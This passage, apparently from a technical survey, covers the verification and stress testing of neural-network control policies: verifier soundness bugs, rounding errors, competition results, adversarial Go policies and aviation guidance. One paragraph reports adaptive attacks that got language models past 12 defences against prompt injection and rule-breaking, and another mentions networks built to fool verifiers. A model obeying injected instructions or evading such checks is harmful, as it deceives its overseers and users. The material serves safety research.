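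The fault network predicts yes or no for each beam because the faults are abrupt, with a beam either returning from the wall or disappearing. A network that generated the distances directly would be continuous, so it would also produce many intermediate distances that never occur, and the verifier would have to consider them all. Image changes such as blur or contrast vary smoothly, so Waite and colleagues could use ordinary generative models for them in a separate, fully simulated task.

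They trained the fault network on all 115 recorded runs from the earlier experiment, which left no separate data for testing. The version they used for verification predicted the state of every beam correctly in 87% of scans. They also compared simulated and real success rates for four of the old controllers. For three, the two rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. The fourth had crashed in all ten real runs but was safe in 29% of the simulated ones, so the model still overestimated the safety of the worst controller.

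Waite and colleagues proved that, with the faults and the denoiser included, one TD3 controller gets through the turn safely from the same 20-centimetre starting range. The proof was split into 8,236 pieces that took about three hours each, or nearly three years of computing time if run one after another. The controller they chose had already been safe in 9 of 10 uncovered runs without a denoiser. A proof for one of the controllers that had crashed repeatedly would have been a stronger test of the method.

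Waite and colleagues left testing on a real car to future work. If the car performed better, that would show that adding a known fault to the model can narrow the sim-to-real gap in that hallway. A hallway with different reflective surfaces would need new recordings, because the fault network learns where the beams disappear in a particular environment.

### Monitoring the assumptions at run time

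Engineers can also keep the original proof and check during operation whether its assumptions hold. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes turning the assumptions into guards that trigger a fail-safe action when an input falls outside the verified conditions. For the racing car, a guard might stop the car when it detects a sudden gap in a wall.

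Some assumptions are harder to check, such as whether the car's tyres grip as the model assumes. The car can't observe this directly, so a monitor has to estimate it from how the car moves. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for combining such estimates. The engineer lists a set of assumptions under which the verifier can prove safety. Each assumption gets a monitor that outputs the probability that it holds, and a formula combines these probabilities into a single confidence in the proof.

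Suppose the proof assumes accurate LiDAR readings and normal grip, and the monitors give these assumptions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If the assumptions are independent, the combined confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The engineer can set a threshold below which a backup controller takes over. If the same reflective floor deflects the laser and makes the tyres slip, the assumptions are not independent, and the product can be wrong.

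The monitors also have to be calibrated, so that assumptions given a probability of 0.8 hold about 80% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the error of the combined confidence, based on the errors of the individual monitors. They are especially concerned with overconfidence, since a missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one. In tests with a mountain car and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations and were better calibrated than the individual ones.

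A useful monitor requires a proof with fairly broad assumptions. If a proof assumes no measurement noise, the monitor will raise the alarm almost constantly on a real system, even when the system is safe. Violating an assumption should also usually lead to danger, or the alarms will be poor evidence about safety. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore start with simple models that they can verify and gradually extend them to cover more of the system's safe behaviour.

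The backup also has to act in time. The racing car takes ten readings a second, so at top speed it travels 24 centimetres between readings, which is most of the 30-centimetre margin in the proof. A monitor that needs several readings to confirm a fault could respond too late if the car is close to a wall.

Calibration depends on the conditions in which engineers measure it. Ruchkin and colleagues define it as an average over the situations the system might meet, weighted by probability. A LiDAR monitor calibrated in hallways where single beams disappear may report high confidence in front of a glass wall that deflects many beams at once.

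## Audits of the verifiers: when the proof itself is wrong

A proof about a policy is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Three faults can make a reported proof false for the policy that actually runs. The verifier may have a bug. It may follow a correct method but make rounding errors in its own calculations. Or it may correctly analyse the network as a mathematical function, while the deployed network rounds its intermediate results and computes something slightly different. (The disputed Aurora proof had another cause, an incorrectly encoded requirement.)

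These faults matter much more for proofs than for counterexamples, which are easy to confirm by running the deployed network. The failures that verifiers found in trained policies therefore remain largely valid even if the verifiers have bugs, but the proofs depend on the verifiers being correct.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

False proofs are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer to the hardest queries. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported a proof for every query about a set of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. According to *SoundnessBench*, those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

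SoundnessBench trains small networks for which the correct answer is known in advance. It draws random inputs with random labels and places a box around each input. For half of the inputs, it also picks a random point near the edge of the box as a counterexample. Training then has two conflicting goals. The network must misclassify the chosen points by a small margin, but correctly classify any other point that an adversarial attack finds in the boxes. Such an attack follows the network's gradient to search for an error. Many verifiers run one before they attempt a proof, so if a counterexample were easy to find, they would stop before using the proof method that the benchmark is meant to test.

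Correcting the network on one attack often undid an earlier correction, so each training step used attacks from the last 300 rounds. Afterwards, the creators searched the boxes with much stronger attacks, including one with 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and kept only the counterexamples that every attack missed. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained, and a tool that reports a proof for any box containing one of them is wrong.

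| Tool | Average-pooling networks (20 counterexamples) | Tanh networks (18) | Vision transformers (20) | All other networks (148) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 false proofs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input domain | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input domain | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
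| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | Not supported | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | Not supported | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its mean, and a library that both tools use assumed that neighbouring windows always sit exactly side by side. It silently computed wrong bounds for networks with any other spacing. The library's developers have since fixed this. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool works with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, but the exact cause remains unknown.

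The shared bug shows a weakness in checking verifiers against each other. Two tools that give the same result may both be wrong, much as two policies trained on the same data may share a fault.

The errors also cluster by type of network, so an average error rate would be misleading. No tool gave a false proof for any of the 137 counterexamples in fully connected or plain convolutional networks with ReLUs, and most verified control policies are of these types. The absence of false proofs is only partly reassuring, because a tool that runs out of time cannot give one. The tools proved only 7.5% to 47.5% of ordinary queries about the networks with one convolutional layer.

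### Wrong verdicts in the competitions

In the 2025 and 2026 competitions, a correct verdict earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout scored nothing. Answering therefore raises a tool's expected score if the answer has more than a 15-in-16 chance of being right. This discourages wild guesses, but a 1-in-16 chance of a false proof would be far too high for an aircraft.

One entrant, SobolBox, returns UNSAT when sampling and local searches fail to find a violation. Its own description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

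| Tool | Wrong in 2025, exact check | Wrong in 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | Wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Vibecheck | Not entered | Not entered | 0 |
| ACT | Not entered | Not entered | 10 |
| SuperSimple | Not entered | Not entered | 14 |
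| Agate | Not entered | Not entered | 955 |

Both columns for 2025 come from the same runs. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because of rounding, so they scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of wrong verdicts from 62 to 495 because more counterexamples counted as valid, and these contradicted more proofs.

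Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance can also make a true property look false. For example, the heater's power is never negative on [0, 2], but it is exactly 0 at x = 2. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, x = 2 would count as a counterexample, and two tools with opposite verdicts could both be right.

The 2026 rules address this by requiring a counterexample's input to lie exactly in the domain. The organisers then run the network on that input with fixed versions of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof for the same query loses 150 points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised.

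The totals for 2026 combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid, which probably explains most of its 955 errors. On a sentence-classification benchmark where 662 queries had a counterexample, Agate received 661 penalties and had no counterexamples accepted.

The same benchmark accounts for 140 of the other tools' 180 wrong verdicts, 86 from NeuralSAT and 54 from nnenum. The reports for 2025 and 2026 list the same version of NeuralSAT. If that is accurate, NeuralSAT's errors may have risen from 5 to 94 because of the new rules or the new selection of queries, not because of a new bug.

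The totals also leave out false proofs for which nobody found a counterexample. In 2026 ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries about vision transformers and got the top score on that benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them and Vibecheck 111. ACT settled only 49 of 200 queries about another set of image classifiers, compared with 160 for α,β-CROWN, though it may have a better method for transformers. The designers of the transformer benchmark had removed queries for which an attack found a counterexample, so false proofs there could easily have gone unnoticed, as they did at first in 2023.

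### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and the result of a sum can depend on its order:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

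(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, both orders give 1. A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and the order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. With parallel processing, the order can change from one run to the next.

A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call this theoretical soundness. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, they prove that it does not guarantee practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain every output that the deployed network could produce.

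The sum above shows why. If the verifier subtracts first, every step is exact and it computes the interval [1, 1] for the result. A deployed network that adds 1 first returns 0, which is outside this interval. If the verifier had also added 1 first, it would have bounded the intermediate result between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the final result between 0 and 2, which includes both possible outputs.

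Szász and colleagues also proved that interval bounds are practically sound if the deployed network always uses the same order and the verifier follows that order, with the same precision and rounding rules. These conditions are realistic for a small controller that runs on a single processor core. If the order can vary, the verifier could follow the orders that produce the smallest and largest outputs, but these are hard to find. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't always work, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. Linear relaxation doesn't avoid the difficulty, because for a plain sum it reduces to interval arithmetic.

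Quantization creates a larger gap between the verified and the deployed network. It stores weights with far fewer digits to save memory and time, which changes the function itself. Suppose a cheap chip can only store the heater's output weights, 1 and −2, as multiples of 0.3. They become 0.9 and −2.1:

f(x) = 0.9·ReLU(x) − 2.1·ReLU(x − 1)

This heater starts to cool the room at 1.75 degrees below target instead of 2. The original proof on [0, 2] is correct, but its conclusion is false for the heater on the chip. The conclusion on [0, 1] happens to hold, because f(x) = 0.9x is never negative there.

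### How large the errors are in ordinary networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much the network's own rounding matters. The certifier in the experiment computes a bound, L, on how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change as the input changes. It certifies an image at radius ε when the winning class leads every other class by more than L·ε. Other researchers had formally verified this certifier, and it calculates with exact fractions, so false certificates could only come from rounding in the network.

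Murray tested three image classifiers in single precision and found false certificates for all of them, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii normally used for these classifiers, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search around every certified test image found no image that the network classified differently. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors are tiny compared with the margin by which most images are certified.

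Lower precision makes the problem worse. When the same networks ran in half precision, Murray found false certificates at radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009. Changing one pixel by one brightness step moves an image by 0.004, so the largest of these errors are as big as a real difference between two images.

Networks deliberately designed to mislead a verifier are much more dangerous. Murray refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates for such networks at the usual radii, and Szász and colleagues fooled each verifier they tested with at least some of their networks. These results are a serious concern for anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted source, but they are weak evidence about a policy that engineers trained themselves. Software bugs are a concern for those policies too, because the pooling bug could affect any network with the wrong window spacing.

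### Wide input domains

Claims about OOD behaviour often need wide input domains. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether wide domains make verifier errors more common, but there are three reasons to expect it. Larger inputs tend to produce larger intermediate values and so larger rounding errors. Widening the domain can lower a function's minimum but never raise it, so a property that still holds may have less margin to absorb those errors. More ReLUs are also unstable over a wider domain, which adds cases to check, and a mistake in any one case can produce a false proof.

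The available figures suggest the effect is usually small. In Amir and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the inputs went up to 1,000, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00006 apart. The average disagreement between good networks was 180, so rounding is very unlikely to have affected which networks the procedure selected. In the 2026 competition, ACAS Xu and cersyve, which use wide domains, made up 6% of the main track's queries but only 3% of the wrong verdicts, excluding Agate.

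Verifier errors also limit the strength of a proof as evidence. If a verifier reports a false proof for 1% of the policies that violate a property, the likelihood ratio of a proof cannot exceed 100, even if the property captures everything that matters. But this limit is far above the ratios of roughly 1.4 to 3 estimated for the racing car, where the physical hallway differed from the model. For a small ReLU policy and a well-tested verifier, the choice of domain, property and environment model is therefore likely to cause more false reassurance than verifier errors. These errors could matter more for a new tool, an unusual type of layer or a network that runs in low precision.

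### Checking proofs and bounding the rounding

A verifier can guard against bugs by writing out its proof for a second, simpler program to check. For the heater on [0, 2], the written proof would be the earlier one, with one case for each state of the second ReLU. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole domain and that f is never negative in either. It does not need the complicated code that chose where to split.

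Such proofs can be very long for large networks. *SoundnessBench* notes that existing methods for producing them are tied to particular verifiers, so these methods cannot be used to audit most other tools. The competition's organisers call mandatory proofs for UNSAT verdicts a long-term goal.

A checker that uses exact fractions also catches rounding errors in the verifier, but not those in the deployed network. Murray's false certificates came from a certifier that was already formally verified and used exact arithmetic.

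Conservative floating-point bounds address this remaining gap. For a sum of n numbers in any order, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1)·u·(sum of the absolute values)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the three-term sum above, this gives 2 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵ = 4. The exact result is 1, so the computed result must lie between about −3 and 5. That range contains both 0 and 1, but it is much wider than necessary.

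Murray's new certifier carries bounds of this kind through all the layers of a network. To certify an input, it requires the winning class to lead by more than L·ε plus the largest change that rounding could cause anywhere in the ball. The certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted and took only milliseconds per input. It lost few certificates on most of the networks. It lost more on the CIFAR-10 photograph classifier, but using measurements from a double-precision run recovered most of them.

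Such bounds can easily become too loose to be useful. In Murray's comparison, GPUPoly, an existing verifier that also accounts for floating-point rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers when it ran in single precision. Murray's method covers only fully connected networks with activation functions that add no rounding of their own, such as ReLU. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program used in the experiments is a separate implementation without a formal proof.

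Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on order. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so addition is exact unless the result is too large to store. Other operations, such as multiplication, can still round, but the rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention this as a possible route to practically sound verification. The engineer must then verify the network with its rounded weights. For the heater on the chip, a verifier would return SAT on [0, 2], with x = 2 as a counterexample.

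## Stress testing compared with verification

Stress testing means running a policy on deliberately hard, shifted or adversarially chosen inputs and recording where it fails. It needs no mathematical description of the network, so it works on networks of any size. Engineers can also test the deployed network on its own chip, so the results include the effects of rounding and quantization errors, which can make a proof's conclusion false. However, a test covers only the cases someone runs.

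### What a clean test record proves

The simplest test draws scenarios at random and counts the failures. Suppose a policy fails in each scenario with probability p, and n independent scenarios produce no failures. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the policy's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

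If a policy fails once in a million runs, 3,000 test runs have only a 0.3% chance of revealing the failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure, or almost six years of testing at one minute per run. If one run fails, the total required rises to about 4.7 million.

The runs must also be independent. Three thousand decisions taken from ten episodes count as only ten trials, and the bound on the failure rate for ten trials is 26%. A controller that drove the racing car safely in all ten real runs could therefore still crash in about a quarter of future runs.

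Selecting the best policy after testing many also weakens the result. If a developer gives 20 runs each to 100 policies that all fail 20% of the time, about one of them will get a perfect record by luck. The formula would then wrongly put its failure rate below 14%. Proofs don't have this problem, because a proof about one policy is equally certain however many others the developer tried.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that produced the scenarios. The faulty heater would show no failures on three thousand readings drawn from [0, 1], but in the earlier cold spell it would cool the room on 3% of readings, thirty times the bound. If the new conditions make no scenario more than w times as likely as it was in the test, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of w. But no finite w exists if the new conditions include scenarios that the test could never produce.

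### Changing the conditions

Developers often keep some environments out of training and use them as a test. If these come from the same distribution as the training environments, they measure in-distribution generalization. To learn about OOD inputs, the tester has to use environments from a different distribution.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress-tested robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They varied seven aspects of simulated tasks, including lighting, object layout and camera position. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions made little difference, but this was not evidence of robustness, because further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether.

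The weakness of this approach is that people choose the changes. A test with seven kinds of change can't reveal sensitivity to an eighth.

### Letting an algorithm look for failures

An optimized search uses the result of each run to choose the next one, so it needs a score for how close each run came to failing. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time that provides such a score. If the racing car must always stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls, the score is its smallest distance from a wall during the run, minus 0.3. A negative score is a violation. A run that comes within 0.35 metres of a wall scores 0.05, whereas pass-or-fail testing would give it the same result as a run down the middle of the hallway.

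If the score is differentiable, the search can follow its gradient. On [0, 3], a search that lowers the heater's output ends at x = 0 if it starts below one degree. The output there is 0, and nothing is wrong. If the search starts above one degree, it ends at x = 3, the worst failure. A search from a random starting point therefore misses the failure one time in three, but ten independent searches would all miss it only about once in 59,000 attempts. In a large network, a far smaller share of starting points may lead to a failure.

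Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. The method treats random disturbances, such as sensor noise or an intruder's manoeuvres, as the moves of an opponent that is rewarded for causing a failure and penalised for each unlikely disturbance. In effect, it maximises the sum of log p(dₜ) over runs that end in failure, where p(dₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t.

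Suppose the heater's room usually loses 0.4 degrees a minute, but in one minute out of ten a draught raises the loss to 0.6. Without draughts, the reading settles at 0.8. The most likely path to a failure starts with three draughty minutes in a row, which raise the reading to 1.0, 1.1 and 1.25. Seven ordinary minutes then raise it past two degrees, where the heater starts to cool the room. This path has a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9⁷, or about 1 in 2,100. It also shows why the heater fails, which the step-wise counterexample at x = 3 does not. Above 1.2 degrees, the heater can no longer keep up with even the ordinary loss.

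A search that oversamples failures can still estimate how common they are in normal operation. Each failure in a scenario s counts as P(s)/S(s) instead of 1, where P(s) is the scenario's probability in normal operation and S(s) is its probability in the search. For the one-in-a-million failure above, if the search draws the failing scenarios 1,000 times as often as normal operation would, 3,000 runs produce three failures on average, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimated failure rate is 3 × 0.001/3,000, or one in a million.

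In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to simulated driving and a simulated humanoid. A strong agent fails too rarely for a search to learn from its failures, so they trained a predictor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent and used it to pick scenarios for testing the final version. Their method found catastrophic failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours, while random testing took days. Random testing sometimes missed the failures entirely, even with as much computation as training had used. The method works best when the final agent fails in roughly the same situations as its predecessors. If the agent has developed a new kind of fault, the search will rarely pick the scenarios that trigger it, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low.

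### Adversaries that learn

The most aggressive tests train a second policy to make the tested policy fail. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing good Go. In its most effective attack, KataGo forms a ring around some of the adversary's stones and doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to prevent its capture. The attack also worked against other Go programs, and human experts learned to use it.

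KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, so positions like those the adversary created were probably rare in its training. A million games without a failure against ordinary strong players would have given a tight statistical bound on its failure rate, but the adversary would still have won almost every game. A new opponent changes the distribution of positions, so a bound computed from games against other opponents doesn't limit how often KataGo loses to the new one.

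Later defences did not solve the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three of them in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* and trained a new adversary against each:

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new adversaries | 81% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer | 78% |

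Some of the defended programs resisted the old attacks, so testing them only with those attacks would have made their defenses look successful. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the ring attack. The fault even appeared in a program with a different architecture, so comparing separately trained programs could have missed it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language model defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or obey instructions hidden in a document. The original papers for most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A low failure rate under attack therefore depends on the attacks tried as much as on the model.

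### Search and proof on the same networks

The 2026 verification competition allows a rough comparison, because some of its entrants rely mainly on search. SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal entry, looks for counterexamples with gradients before it tries to prove anything. SobolBox samples the domain evenly and refines the most promising points, using only the network's outputs. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the main track:

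| Tool | Benchmarks entered | Counterexamples found | UNSAT verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 24 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 1,007 | 544 |
| SobolBox | 11 | 355 | 204, without proof |

SuperSimple, a basic gradient search, found 85% as many counterexamples as the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, and did so on fewer benchmarks. But the sentence-classification benchmark inflates that figure, because it alone had 662 queries with a counterexample. If both tools found all 662, then SuperSimple found 345 counterexamples on the other benchmarks and α,β-CROWN found 520, a share of about two-thirds.

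SobolBox also entered the sentence benchmark. It found 355 counterexamples in total, so it missed at least 307 of the 662 in that benchmark. The networks there have only 30 inputs, but the time limit was just 20 seconds per query. Gradients probably explain much of the difference between the two searches.

Searching for counterexamples cannot prove that none exist, and 63% of the queries that α,β-CROWN settled were settled by such a proof. For example, half of the competition's 3-SAT formulas have no solution, and confirming this by trying every combination of values for 100 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

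Search can also miss failures, such as most of the counterexamples planted in *SoundnessBench* and the high-speed near-collisions in Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu. This matters less when the goal is to rank policies, since gradients and random samples often ranked them as well as a verifier did.

The computing time needed for a proof varies enormously. One benchmark in the competition came from a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, and these timeouts used about 35 days of computing. For the hardest network, it certified 60.3% of the images and timed out on another 14.3%, so the true share of images on which this network is robust lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. A search for counterexamples can narrow this range only by lowering the upper bound, because raising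 the lower bound requires proof that the network is robust on more images.

The difficulty of verifying a network can even depend on how it is written. A tool called Relusplitter makes verification harder by rewriting a network so that it has more unstable ReLUs but computes exactly the same function. A test that uses only the network's outputs gives the same result for both versions.

Engineers can usually use both stress testing and verification. The verifier NNV, for example, first runs simulations on a fixed number of inputs and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the property.

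### What each method takes for granted

| Method | Access to the network | Knowledge of the environment | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise verification | All weights, and only layers the tool supports | The range of possible inputs | No decision in the domain violates the property |
| Closed-loop verification | All weights, and only layers the tool supports | A model of how states change | No run in that model violates the property |
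| Random sampling | The ability to run it | A simulator or a real site, and a way to draw scenarios | A limit on the failure rate in those scenarios |
| Optimized search or trained adversary | The ability to run it many times, sometimes with gradients | Usually a simulator | This particular search found no failure |

A search that finds no failures gives no statistical guarantee by itself, because it doesn't draw its inputs independently from a fixed distribution. It can still be good evidence if the same search reliably finds known faults in similar policies.

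Testing also requires a much less formal specification of the property. A verifier needs a formula over numbers it can compute, while a tester can record whether the robot hit something. In the earlier glass door example, a physical test in that building would reveal the problem even if nobody had thought about glass. The test measures harm directly, including the part that the proof does not bound.

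Changing environments cause trouble for both methods. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, criticises the usual practice of training a policy and then verifying it, because the environment and the goals may change later. In one example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut that its learned model predicts to be safe, but forklifts, which the robot has never seen, use the route. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has gathered enough data. The paper is a research agenda, and the proposed system has not been tested.

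### Policies that verifiers can't handle

Many of the most capable policies are far too large for current verifiers. A robotics or language model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times as large as the biggest network in the competition and roughly 100,000 times as large as the vision transformers in its ViT benchmark.

Transformers are hard to verify for reasons besides size. Fixing the state of every ReLU does not make a transformer linear, because attention computes weights with the exponential function and multiplies them by other quantities that depend on the input. Marzari and colleagues add that transformers read histories of varying length, which existing methods struggle to represent. Their overview of verification methods has only one entry for transformers, and it is not ready for use on trained policies.

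Recurrent policies carry a memory from one step to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions. Verifying such a policy requires specifying which memories can occur. Suppose a heater stores the previous temperature reading, and the room can't change by more than one degree between readings. A reading of 0 followed by a reading of 3 is impossible, but a verifier that allows both to take any value in [0, 3] could return this pair as a counterexample. In a real network, the memory is a long list of numbers without clear meanings, and which lists can occur depends partly on the policy's own actions.

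The number of joint situations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five robots with 100 possible situations each have 10 billion joint situations. Marzari and colleagues consider checking each robot separately, but leave open when this is enough to guarantee that the team is safe. It is not always enough, because two robots that each correctly give way at a door can block each other forever.

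The property is also hard to write down for language models. The sentence benchmark shows how researchers work around this. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier then uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The benchmark represents each question by the smallest box that contains the points for its generated rewordings, and the verifier checks that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box.

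Such a proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produces its inputs. A new rewording can fall outside the verified box. Many points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample might not be something a user could type.

### Certificates based on samples

For models of this size, the available guarantees mostly come from sampling. Randomized smoothing, for example, certifies a vote over noisy copies of a single input. Other methods bound how often the model violates a property on inputs from a stated distribution.

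NNV offers one such method, based on conformal prediction, for networks that are too large for its exact analysis. Each of n randomly drawn inputs gets a score, such as the margin by which the network satisfies the property. If a new input comes from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that the new score is lower than all the others is at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 inputs, that chance is at most 1 in 1,000. The bound doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it applies equally to a transformer and to the heater.

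This probability averages over the random draw of the 999 inputs as well as the new one. The bound of 3/n instead limits the failure rate of one fixed model, with a stated confidence. Neither result rules out a failure somewhere in the domain.

Marzari and colleagues describe PT-LiRPA, a hybrid method that combines linear relaxation with probabilistic reasoning. It bounds the probability of an unsafe action within a region without assuming a particular kind of noise. But it still has to propagate bounds through the network, and their overview lists it only for fully connected and convolutional networks.

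Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied sampling to language models in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They added random text to the start of prompts that differed only in the group of people they mentioned, and checked whether the answers treated the groups differently. The certificate is a confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased response. Computing it requires no access to the weights, so the method also works for models available only through a company's servers.

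These certificates apply only to the distribution that was sampled. Suppose a language model answers 3,000 random prompts without a violation. The bound on its violation rate is 0.1%, which would still allow 10,000 violations a day in a service that handles 10 million similar prompts a day. The bound gives no protection against a user who searches for a harmful prompt, because that user isn't drawing from the same distribution. The certificate also depends on how the answers are judged. If an automatic judge misses half of the violations, the bound applies only to the ones it detects.

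For robots, the samples can be whole runs in the physical world, so testers don't need a model of the environment. Fifty-nine successful runs in a row show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, and 299 lower that limit to 1%. The guarantee covers only the site, tasks and range of conditions from which the testers drew the runs, so it no longer applies if the robot moves to another building.

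### How aviation guidance combines the methods

Aviation regulators expect several kinds of evidence at once. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks developers to show that an AI system works safely "within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring and checks on whether the data are representative.

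The declared domain corresponds to Ψ in the coverage bound. Proofs and tests provide evidence about how the system behaves inside that domain. Monitoring can show how often real inputs fall outside it, which no proof can show. EASA asks how the operator will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge cases as well as normal ones.

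In April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a joint study that examined the role of proofs. They concluded that formal methods can help assess a learned model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. They demonstrated the methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. Maintenance crews use its output on the ground, so an error is less immediately dangerous than one in a flight controller. They recommended no particular tool and said that formal methods need to scale better before developers can use them on larger models.

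In slides about the project, Cofer (2023) defines robustness by how a system responds to inputs near the boundary of its operational domain. This definition is more relevant to generalization than one based on small changes to a training image. But inputs well beyond the boundary are still left to monitoring and a backup system.

EASA's principle for AI-based tools would also suit verifiers. The agency says that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should meet requirements that match the risk. By the same reasoning, a verifier that writes out its proofs for a separate checker would need less scrutiny than one whose verdicts engineers accept without a check.

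EASA is still developing this guidance. The latest final version of its concept paper on AI, Issue 02 from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists or cooperates with people. EASA describes the objectives in that issue as usable but not definitive. In June 2026, it published a proposed Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August.

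EASA is developing binding rules separately. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the standards to individual areas of aviation.
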